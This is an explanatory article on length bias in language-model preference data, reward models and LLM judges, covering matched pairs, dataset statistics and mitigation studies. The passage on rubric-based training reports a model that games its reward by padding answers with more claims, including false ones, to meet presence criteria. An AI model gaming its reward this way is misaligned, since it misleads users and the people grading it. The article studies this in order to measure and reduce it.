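# Length bias in preference datasets and its detection with matched pairs

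## Preference comparisons and what counts as length bias

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer or shorter responses from a language model when their quality does not warrant it. It matters because developers train and grade language models partly by comparison. A person or another AI system judges two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train models that score responses. If the judges tend to favour longer responses, the scoring models can learn this bias, and a chatbot trained on their scores may write needlessly long responses. Researchers look for length bias in the statistics of the collected choices, and they test the scoring models with pairs of responses that differ in length but as little as possible otherwise.

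### One record and its label

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. In an invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and one response is "Because it dries out." The other response explains that the starch in the crumb recrystallises, adds that a refrigerator speeds this up, and recommends the freezer for any bread that will sit for more than two days. The label marks the longer response as preferred, so it is the chosen response and the shorter one is the rejected response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write such a dataset as a set of triples $(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-)$, where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ the chosen response and $y_i^-$ the rejected response.

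The triple doesn't record why the response was chosen. The chosen response here is longer, but it is also more accurate, since bread goes stale even in a sealed bag, and it includes advice. The label would be the same if the person choosing had cared about only one of these things. The label also doesn't mean the chosen response is correct. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

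The label often comes from a paid annotator. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 records, for which three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if even those differed too much, and otherwise averaged them. Most of this detail never reaches the model because, according to Lambert, graded judgements are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

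Preference comparisons also come from votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, introduced a public website that collects them. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one of them, calls a tie or rejects both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The models' names appear only after the vote. Some datasets use votes that people cast for other purposes. For example, Singhal and colleagues use a dataset whose labels come from upvotes on answers at the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

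Finally, the label can come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Wang and colleagues list two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose creators used OpenAI's GPT-4 this way. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its criteria include helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and a few lines later it has an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. These instructions conflict slightly, because adding detail makes a response longer.

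### From comparisons to scores

A mark out of ten would seem to carry more information than a bare choice. People are not good at giving such marks, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, has the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. So developers collect choices and then need a way to turn them back into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

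$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that someone prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose response 1 has a score of 2.0 and response 2 a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so response 1 should win with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, or about 69 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give 50. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would also give 69, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

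A reward model is a model that learns from a preference dataset to give a response a numerical score. Developers usually start from a language model and, as Lambert describes, add a small final layer that outputs one number. Training then runs the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse. The labels are known, the scores are not, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make this loss small on average:

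$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the label favours response 1 and 1.17 if it favours response 2. In the second case, the scores rank the responses in the opposite order to the label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is more than twice as large in magnitude (0.69 against 0.31).

The loss does not account for why a response was chosen. If longer responses are labeled "chosen" more often than not, a model that has learned no better predictor can lower its average loss by giving longer responses higher scores.

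*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference model" for both reward models and LLM judges. The shared term is useful because both can be given the same pair of responses, but their outputs differ. A reward model scores each response separately, so one can see how large the gap between the scores is. An LLM judge in a pairwise comparison reads both responses together and typically returns only a choice between them.

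### What the scores are for

Developers use a reward model to get a better policy, which is the language model they train with the reward model or whose outputs they select with it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring responses more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Left alone, it would drift towards any text that happens to score well, gibberish included, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The quantity they maximise is

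$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets the price of each step away.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring response.

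A small error in a reward model's scores can have a large effect on best-of-N selection. Suppose the model adds 0.8 to a response's score merely because it is long. It then predicts that people will choose a long response over an equally good short one 69% of the time instead of 50%, which is a moderate error. Best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-scoring draft, so a long draft always beats short ones of equal merit, and a bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect. A larger N makes this worse if it adds more long drafts to the pool. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that more samples can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

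### Three claims about length

People who speak of length bias may have any of these claims in mind:

- Longer responses win more often.
- A preference model's score rises when only the length of a response increases.
- That rise is more than the quality of the response warrants.

Only the last one is a claim of length bias. It is also the hardest to establish, and evidence for the others is often treated as evidence for it.

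How often longer responses win depends on the comparisons as well as the judge, so a high win rate doesn't by itself show length bias. Suppose the longer response is more accurate in 70 of 100 comparisons. A judge who considers only accuracy will pick the longer response 70 times. A judge who favors length, meanwhile, may pick long and short responses equally often if the long ones are mostly rambling, because the rambling offsets the preference for length.

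To say that the score rises with length alone is to make a causal claim about a preference model. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out the difference for attributes of text in general. Applied to length, the easy quantity to compute is the gap between two averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{long}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{short}]$$

where $R$ is the reward. Anything that tends to come along with length in the dataset, such as accuracy or tidy formatting, gets mixed into this gap. The causal quantity is instead

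$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{long version}) - R(\text{short version})]$$

with both versions belonging to the same response and everything except length held constant. A positive value is a length preference. The trouble is that nobody ever observes both versions. A dataset holds the response that somebody wrote, and its longer or shorter twin has to come from somewhere else.

A proven preference for length is not necessarily a bias. If a prompt asks for a 300-word cover letter, a 100-word letter falls short on length alone. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate goal for optimisation, since longer responses may be more informative. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define bias formally. They divide what a judge might respond to into qualities $Q$ that bear on the task and attributes $Z$ that do not. A judge is biased if its verdicts shift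 systematically with $Z$ while $Q$ stays fixed.

The definition is clear, but applying it to length requires the user to decide first whether the extra words belong in $Z$. In the cover letter example, they clearly do not. Researchers use different standards to decide this. Some hold correctness fixed, as in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), while others go by what human readers prefer.

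Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. In one of their examples, a judge prefers a response that gives the square root of 36 as 7. The judge has missed an arithmetic mistake. Even if the wrong answer were also longer, the verdict would not be evidence of length bias.

Definitions also differ on direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* uses the term "verbosity bias", which by definition favours long responses. A definition in *BiasScope* (2026) covers a preference for longer "(or shorter)" outputs. This wider definition is more useful because it includes bias towards short responses. For example, a reward model trained hard against padding might mark down a recipe for including the oven temperature.

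### A matched pair

The missing twin is something one can write. A matched pair consists of two responses to one prompt, made to differ in length and as little else as possible. Here is a 15-word answer to the question about bread:

> Bread goes stale because its starch slowly recrystallises, which makes the crumb firm and dry.

And here is a 45-word answer with the same facts:

> Bread goes stale because its starch slowly recrystallises, leaving the crumb firm and dry.

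Suppose a reward model scores the short answer 1.2 and the long one 2.0. In the record at the start, the longer response was also more accurate and more helpful, so any of these differences could have earned it the label. In this pair, accuracy and helpfulness can't explain the 0.8 difference in score, so it comes from something about the thirty extra words, in this wording and for this prompt.

The reward model may have scored the long answer higher for some reason other than its length. The long answer also repeats the question and addresses the reader as "you", and perhaps the reward model gives higher scores to a chatty tone. These differences are off-target changes, meaning changes to anything besides the property the rewrite was meant to alter. It is very hard to triple the length of a sentence without causing one.

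The scores alone cannot show whether the 0.8 is unwarranted. The padding adds no facts and takes up the reader's time, so most people would probably say that it deserves no reward. But that is a guess, and some readers may find the slower version easier to follow. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses controlled pairs for which the expected verdict is a tie, so a preference for either answer counts as bias. Someone who thinks padding is a fault would reply that the short answer should win and that even a tie is too generous to the long one. On that view, a judge that picks the short answer is correct, even though the tie rule would count its choice as a bias towards brevity.

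An LLM judge that must name a winner will do so even when it has no preference, and it will then pick the longer response about half the time. It may also favour whichever response comes first. A single verdict for the longer response is therefore weak evidence, so researchers use a diagnostic suite, which is a fixed set of matched pairs with a scoring rule. If the judge picks the longer response in 52 of 100 pairs, chance could explain the result. At 80 of 100, chance is no longer a serious explanation, but a chatty tone might be, if the same rewriting habit gave the longer response that tone in every pair.

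## Why longer responses tend to win comparisons

The simplest reason longer responses tend to win comparisons is that most of them say more, and preferring them for that need not involve any bias. Other causes have less to do with merit. Readers may take length as a sign of care, judging criteria often reward whatever a response includes, and LLM judges learn from people who already tend to choose longer responses.

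These causes are hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes length as partly informative about quality, with several mechanisms acting through it at once. The paper calls a feature spurious if the quality of a response does not depend on it once the response's other features are held fixed. Preference data alone are not enough to fully determine whether length is spurious in this sense.

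### More words usually carry more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the information in a response from its other merits. They assume that the quality $Q$ of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, in the eyes of an annotator $e$, has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it with the conditional entropy of the response given the instruction. On this account, long responses win because their $H$ is larger, and adding words that carry no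 information does not help a response win.

To test this, they used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses. GPT-4 wrote the references, wrote the test responses under various prompts, and judged the comparisons. Test responses as good as the references should therefore win half the time.

In one group of tests, the researchers varied desirability and kept entropy close to that of the original responses. They repeated GPT-4's response three times in a row, which added length but no information. The repeated text won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. They also prompted GPT-4 for "verbose" responses full of broad, unrelated detail, and these lost by a wide margin, as did biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic responses.

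The responses in the other group differed in information. GPT-4 answered the same instructions twice, once when asked to be brief and once when asked to be comprehensive. With GPT-4 as the judge, the concise responses won 16% of their comparisons with the originals, and the detailed ones won 66%. When 25 researchers and professionals from the tech industry judged the same responses, the figures were 11% and 62%.

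These results make it very unlikely that the judge simply rewards word count, since such a judge would have picked the tripled text every time. They don't rule out a smaller reward for length. A judge could penalize the tripled text because it looks like a malfunction, yet still slightly favor ordinary padding. Unrelated detail is also a fault, regardless of length. Neither test used fluent, on-topic padding like that in the bread example. The detailed responses had both more words and more information, so either could explain their success.

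Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer within five word ranges, which later became the length-matched benchmark AdapAlpaca. They compared each set with the original responses, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
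| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate falls for the longest responses even though entropy is still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute this to desirability, because very long responses can become less consistent. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their definition of desirability as independent of length. If long responses tend to lose consistency, desirability does depend on length, at least in practice. They also never measure desirability on its own, so they could attribute any unexpected loss to it.

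The plus sign in the formula is also doubtful, because it implies that a given amount of information improves a bad response as much as a good one. If a response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, three more sentences on when and how to take that dose would add information and so raise the quality calculated by the formula. Most readers would say that the extra detail is worthless or makes the response worse. Hu and colleagues hint at this when they limit the benefit of information to responses whose desirability has not suffered. The formula also adds a probability to an entropy without weights to set their relative importance. It is more useful as a reminder that desirability and information both matter than as a way to calculate quality.

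Hu and colleagues base their entropy measure on earlier work on matrix entropy, which measures how varied a language model's internal representation of a text is. It can detect repetition but doesn't measure whether the content is true or useful, and the responses full of unrelated detail had about the same entropy as the originals. Entropy also rises slowly with length. The responses in the last row of the table are six times as long as those in the first, but their entropy is only 25% higher. The experiments therefore support the fairly modest claim that varied content helps a response win as long as nothing else is wrong with it.

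### Length as a sign of effort and coverage

Readers who can't check whether a response is correct have to judge it by what they can see, including its length. They may take four paragraphs on how a pension is taxed as a sign that the writer researched the subject. With human writers this is often a sensible guess, because writing takes time. But a language model can produce another paragraph in seconds, so the length of its response is a poor sign of care. Long responses can also seem safer. A patient who doesn't know which of five side effects matters may prefer the response that lists them all.

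Medical comparisons are a demanding test of this idea, since doctors can check much of what they read. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from a platform on which more than 700 clinicians chose between responses from unnamed models. The clinicians also rated the responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A negative rating meant the content was misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable. The researchers could therefore compare each choice with the same clinician's ratings.

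The winning responses were systematically longer but were often rated no safer. Among 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the clinician rated the chosen response no higher than the other for harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%. In 19.8% of cases, the chosen response was rated no higher on any safety criterion.

Most of the cases in those figures are ties. The clinician rated the chosen response strictly lower than the other in only 4.0% of cases for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. When two responses are equally safe, a clinician has good reason to choose on other grounds.

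To find what else might have decided the choice between responses, Elhassan and colleagues fitted statistical models that predict it from different groups of features. They compared the models' fit using a pseudo-$R^2$, where 0 means no better than guessing. The model based on differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, the one based on the group they call the "surface signal" scored 0.588, and the one based on all features scored 0.731.

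The surface signal combines length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Clarity and completeness are good reasons for a doctor to prefer a response, so this result doesn't show that doctors favored length over substance. How much length contributes by itself remains unknown. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Once the safety ratings are in the model, everything else adds only 0.180 to the fit.

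The researchers also found that clinicians rated 49.6% of the longer responses negatively for accuracy, compared with 24.1% of the shorter ones, with a similar gap for harmlessness. These rates pool all the cases, whereas the winning responses were longer than their rivals for the same case. Hard cases may draw longer responses, and negative accuracy ratings were more common when the case description was long (38.7%) than when it was short (23.7%). Doctors therefore did not necessarily prefer the more dangerous response in each pair.

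Longer responses may win partly because readers notice their thoroughness more easily than their errors. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, a 10-sentence response has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 30-sentence response has a 45% chance. A busy reader who checks three or four sentences will miss most of these errors but will quickly see that the long response is thorough.

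Elhassan and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge does not protect readers from being swayed by surface features. However, they had no lay readers for comparison, so they cannot tell from their data whether expertise offers some protection. They also did not vary how much time the clinicians had for checking. Their results fit the idea that readers use length as a substitute for checks they cannot make, but they did not test this directly.

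### Criteria that ask what is present

Some forms of training replace the single judgement of "better" with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. An LLM checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a medical rubric, which requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. This is a presence criterion, because a response meets it by including specific content. An absence criterion penalises something undesirable, such as a false claim.

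Presence criteria, which reward a response for including something, favour longer responses because an added sentence can meet one of them and will rarely undo one already met. An added sentence can only hurt a response on absence criteria, which require it to leave something out. But if a rubric has nine presence criteria and one absence criterion, each worth one point, a paragraph that supplies two missing facts and makes the one forbidden error still raises the score by one point out of ten.

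Real rubrics are about as lopsided as this invented one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or beside the point.

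After training with such rubrics on medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, met 42.5% of presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence criteria, down from 51.6%. Its responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Three leading LLMs then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

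The reversal is good evidence that criteria influence which response wins, because the judges and the models they compared stayed the same. It also shows that LLM judges can favour the shorter response when the longer one is bloated and their criteria include conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence criteria and length only correlational, since they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

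Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried different balances with the same small model and medical prompts from the same collection. The usual rubric reward made responses 3.8 times as long on average, and GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, preferred them to the original model's responses in only 3.1% of comparisons. Giving absence criteria more weight helped little, which suggests that the weights were not the whole problem. Responses were still 3.7 times as long as the original ones and won 8.5% of comparisons. Adding two criteria to every prompt, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, also helped little. Those responses were 3.5 times as long and won 4.3%.

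Ryu and colleagues had more success when they scored every sentence. They define precision $P$ as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine it with recall $R$, the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

$\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, a rambling response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while a tighter one with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.6 scores 0.65. Under this reward, responses were only 1.5 times as long as the original model's and won 68.0% of comparisons. Recall fell slightly, from 35.7% under the usual reward to 32.5%.

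The balance of the weights is only part of the explanation. An absence criterion typically forbids a particular mistake, and a response can avoid every forbidden mistake and still ramble. A general rule against padding is a single yes-or-no item on a long list, so once a response has broken it, further padding doesn't lower the score. If the reward instead counts sentences, each unnecessary one lowers the score. The size of the effect also depends on the subject. On science prompts, the usual reward made responses only 1.7 times as long, and they won 38.6% of comparisons.

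Most preference datasets don't rely on such rubrics, but people who compare two responses side by side may do something similar. If one answer about bread mentions the freezer and the other doesn't, the omission is easy to spot, whereas a superfluous sentence seldom looks like a mistake.

### How LLM judges acquire the preference

LLM judges learn first from human-written text and then, usually, from human preference data. The text probably contributes to their tendency to favor longer responses, since careful explanations of difficult subjects tend to be long. There is more evidence about the preference data. Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten widely used reward models score concise, original and detailed responses from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed responses the highest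 average score and the concise ones the lowest.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that human labellers favour detailed responses and that reward models then learn to treat length itself as a merit. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the detailed responses contained more information, and an unbiased reward model might have ranked them in the same order. GPT-4's verdicts on the concise and detailed responses were also within about five percentage points of people's. Such agreement would be expected if GPT-4 had learned the preference from people, but also if both favoured the detailed responses for their information.

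The 14 datasets include UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. A reward model trained on such a dataset learns another model's preferences, and it is hard to tell how much of those preferences originally came from people.

Pairs that people rated as equal provide a better test of whether a judge favors length more than people do. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models that listen to spoken responses and choose the better one. They converted text conversations from Chatbot Arena into synthetic speech, then selected pairs that voters had called ties and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens (short words or pieces of words). A judge that agreed with the voters should have picked the longer and shorter responses about equally often. Every judge picked the longer one more often, by a statistically significant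 margin ($p < 0.01$), even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

A tie between voters, though, may only mean that the difference was too small for a visitor to care about, which doesn't prove that the two responses are equally good. If the longer response was usually slightly better, the judges were right to choose it. They were prompted to use ties sparingly and to consider level of detail, among other things, so a small advantage in detail could decide their choice. Visitors also voted on the written versions, and a response may come across differently when someone hears it.

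However, if the voters themselves gave some credit for length, a tie suggests that the shorter response was slightly better in other respects, which makes the judges' preference for the longer one harder to defend.

The preference for longer responses did little practical damage. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of chatbots still correlated at over 0.9 with the ranking from human votes. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the preference did not favor any particular chatbot.

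### A weaker preference in the PiKa data

Some preference models favor longer responses only slightly. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a preference dataset without human labels. GPT-4o wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected. In a sample of 5,000 prompts with five responses each, the longest response was chosen for only 30.8% of prompts. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the average of 4,969 for rejected ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the main factor in the reward model's scores.

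That conclusion is fair. The reward model chose the longest of five responses 30.8% of the time, about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance. Over 5,000 prompts, luck cannot explain a difference of that size.

Yin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.31 between length and score, so length accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores. This correlation is hard to interpret because it pools scores from different prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt.

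Length was also unlikely to matter much among the PiKa responses, which all came from one model and were typically around 800 or 900 words long. In the word-range test by Hu and colleagues, going from 146 to 355 words more than doubled the win rate, while going from 708 to 913 lowered it. A reward model that heavily penalises short responses could show almost no effect of length on the PiKa data because the data contain so few short responses.

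## What length statistics of a preference dataset can show

The 30.8% for the PiKa data comes from a simple count, and researchers can compute several such statistics without writing new responses. They can count how often the longer response is chosen, correlate a reward model's scores with length, compare only responses of similar length, or estimate the contribution of length by regression and subtract it. These methods often reveal a strong association between length and reward, but they can't show how much of it is due to length itself, because longer responses also tend to differ in quality.

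### How often the longer response is chosen

A useful yardstick is a rule that ignores the text and always predicts that the longer response was chosen. If length had nothing to do with the labels, the rule would be right half the time. Singhal and colleagues applied it to three datasets with very different labels:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, with labels from people.
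- Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with labels from upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, and nobody judged them. A language model wrote both replies under different prompts, for example with the instruction "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one.

The rule of picking the longer response is right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These imbalances are mild, and other datasets have similar or larger ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the chosen response is longer in 58% of its test pairs. For MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human votes, the figure is roughly 70% of usable comparisons, according to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026).

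Such percentages depend on what counts as longer. Counting any difference in length treats a one-word difference like a 300-word difference, so many near-ties can pull the figure towards 50%. *BA-DPO* (2026) instead counts a response as longer only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response. In the MultiPref dataset, 58.7% of judgements involve such a pair, and the longer response is preferred in 73% of those. This is higher than 55.7%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 73% excludes pairs with smaller differences in length.

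Average lengths can hide a length imbalance. In the data for *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. If the chosen response in a dataset were 20 characters longer in nine pairs out of ten and 180 characters shorter in the tenth, the averages would be equal even though the longer response was chosen 90% of the time.

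Preferred responses can also be generally shorter than rejected ones. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports that the preferred responses were generally shorter in its training pairs for the language model Phi-3 but longer in those for Llama 3. A dataset's length imbalance therefore partly reflects which model wrote the responses, not just the labellers' preferences.

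Researchers can apply the same idea to a preference model by splitting the test pairs into those where the longer response was chosen and those where the shorter one was. A model that always prefers the longer response gets every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong. If the first group makes up 58% of the pairs, as above, the model scores 58% overall. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines a length-bias score as the accuracy on the first group minus the accuracy on the second. A judge with 80% accuracy on the first group and 60% on the second scores +20 points.

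This score is more informative than a raw count because it uses the labels as a stand-in for quality. But if the labellers favoured longer responses, a judge that shares their bias will look neutral. The groups may also differ in difficulty. If longer winners tend to win by wide margins and shorter winners by narrow ones, a judge that ignores length will make more mistakes on the shorter winners and get a positive score.

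### How closely reward follows length

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from LLaMA-7B, a small language model. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations. Unlike the PiKa correlation, this measure compares scores only within the same prompt.

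| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after length balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after length balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The correlations are high. On WebGPT, length accounts for about half of the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt, even though WebGPT has the mildest imbalance of the datasets.

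Correlations in later reward models are often lower. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between length and reward. They averaged absolute values, so a preference for shorter responses also counts toward the figure. They also pooled scores from different prompts, so the figure can't safely be compared directly with the 0.72 for WebGPT.

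A negative correlation with length is unsurprising when the labels are based on a quality that short responses often have. For example, a short refusal is often the most harmless response, and when Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its correlation with length was about −0.3.

### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

A 56–44 imbalance in the labels can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between length and the model's scores. This is partly because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how much the reward rises with each extra word.

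Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score when a response is one standard deviation longer. If unrelated features of the responses spread the scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation with length is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose the model has learned less about those other features, so that they spread the scores by only 0.1. The correlation rises to 0.71, even though the reward for length hasn't changed. The scores of a reward model that learns a little about length and hardly anything else will correlate strongly with length.

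Singhal and colleagues found signs of this when they followed individual pairs through training. They trained the model for five passes over the data, recorded the gap $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ for each pair after every pass, and averaged the gaps from the last four passes. A large positive average means that the model scored the response labeled as preferred well above the other, and a large negative average means that it scored that response well below.

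For most pairs, the average gap was close to zero, which means the model had learned little from them. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average gap and tested the always-longer rule on each group. The longer response was usually the chosen one where the model was confidently right and the rejected one where it was confidently wrong. The model's confident predictions therefore tended to favor the longer response, whether or not that was correct. This pattern was clearest for WebGPT.

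Length is probably easy for a model to learn because it works the same way for every prompt. Each pair with a longer winner pushes the model towards rewarding length, and each pair with a shorter winner pushes it back. On WebGPT, the winner is longer in about 56% of pairs and shorter in 44%, so the net push towards length is small but steady. The features of a correct answer about magnets have little in common with those of a correct answer about sleep, so the model has to learn far more about correctness before doing so lowers its loss across the dataset.

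Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which the longer response wins, caused most of the length bias. To test this, they trained new reward models on only the pairs on which the original models had low confidence, about half of the data. The correlation between length and reward fell to 0.31 on Stack but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy fell on all three. Easy pairs may contribute to the preference for length, but it evidently doesn't depend on them.

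A more direct remedy is to balance the data. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, in steps of ten tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, for example, they randomly dropped pairs from the larger group until the counts matched, so that length alone no longer predicted the label.

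On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the correlation but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Lost data probably doesn't explain the drop, since evening out a 56–44 split need not remove much more than a tenth of the pairs. More likely, most of the original model's modest accuracy came from length or from things that go with it.

Balancing worked best on Stack. Accuracy also fell there, to 61.9%, but the model had clearly learned something besides length. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and simulated judges preferred the shorter policy's responses 57% of the time.

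On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove there. But a model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if the model doesn't use length. If the rejected replies in RLCD are vague because they were generated with a prompt for unhelpful replies, a model trained on the balanced data could still learn to reward specific detail. Its scores on new responses would then correlate with length, because more detailed responses are usually longer.

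Adding data worked better than removing it. The researchers created extra pairs in which the preferred response answers the prompt and the rejected one was written for a different prompt. These pairs teach the model to check whether a response is on topic, which it can't determine from length. Correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets.

Balancing on length can also introduce a new problem. When Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced response lengths in a benchmark for LLM judges, they found they had replaced a difference in verbosity with a difference in difficulty.

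### Comparing responses of similar length

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and compares only responses of about the same length. Singhal and colleagues used it to measure what a policy gains from reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, training with the learned reward raised the average reward by 0.82 and the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. They sorted responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide, measured the change in reward within each band, and averaged the changes, giving more weight to bands with more responses.

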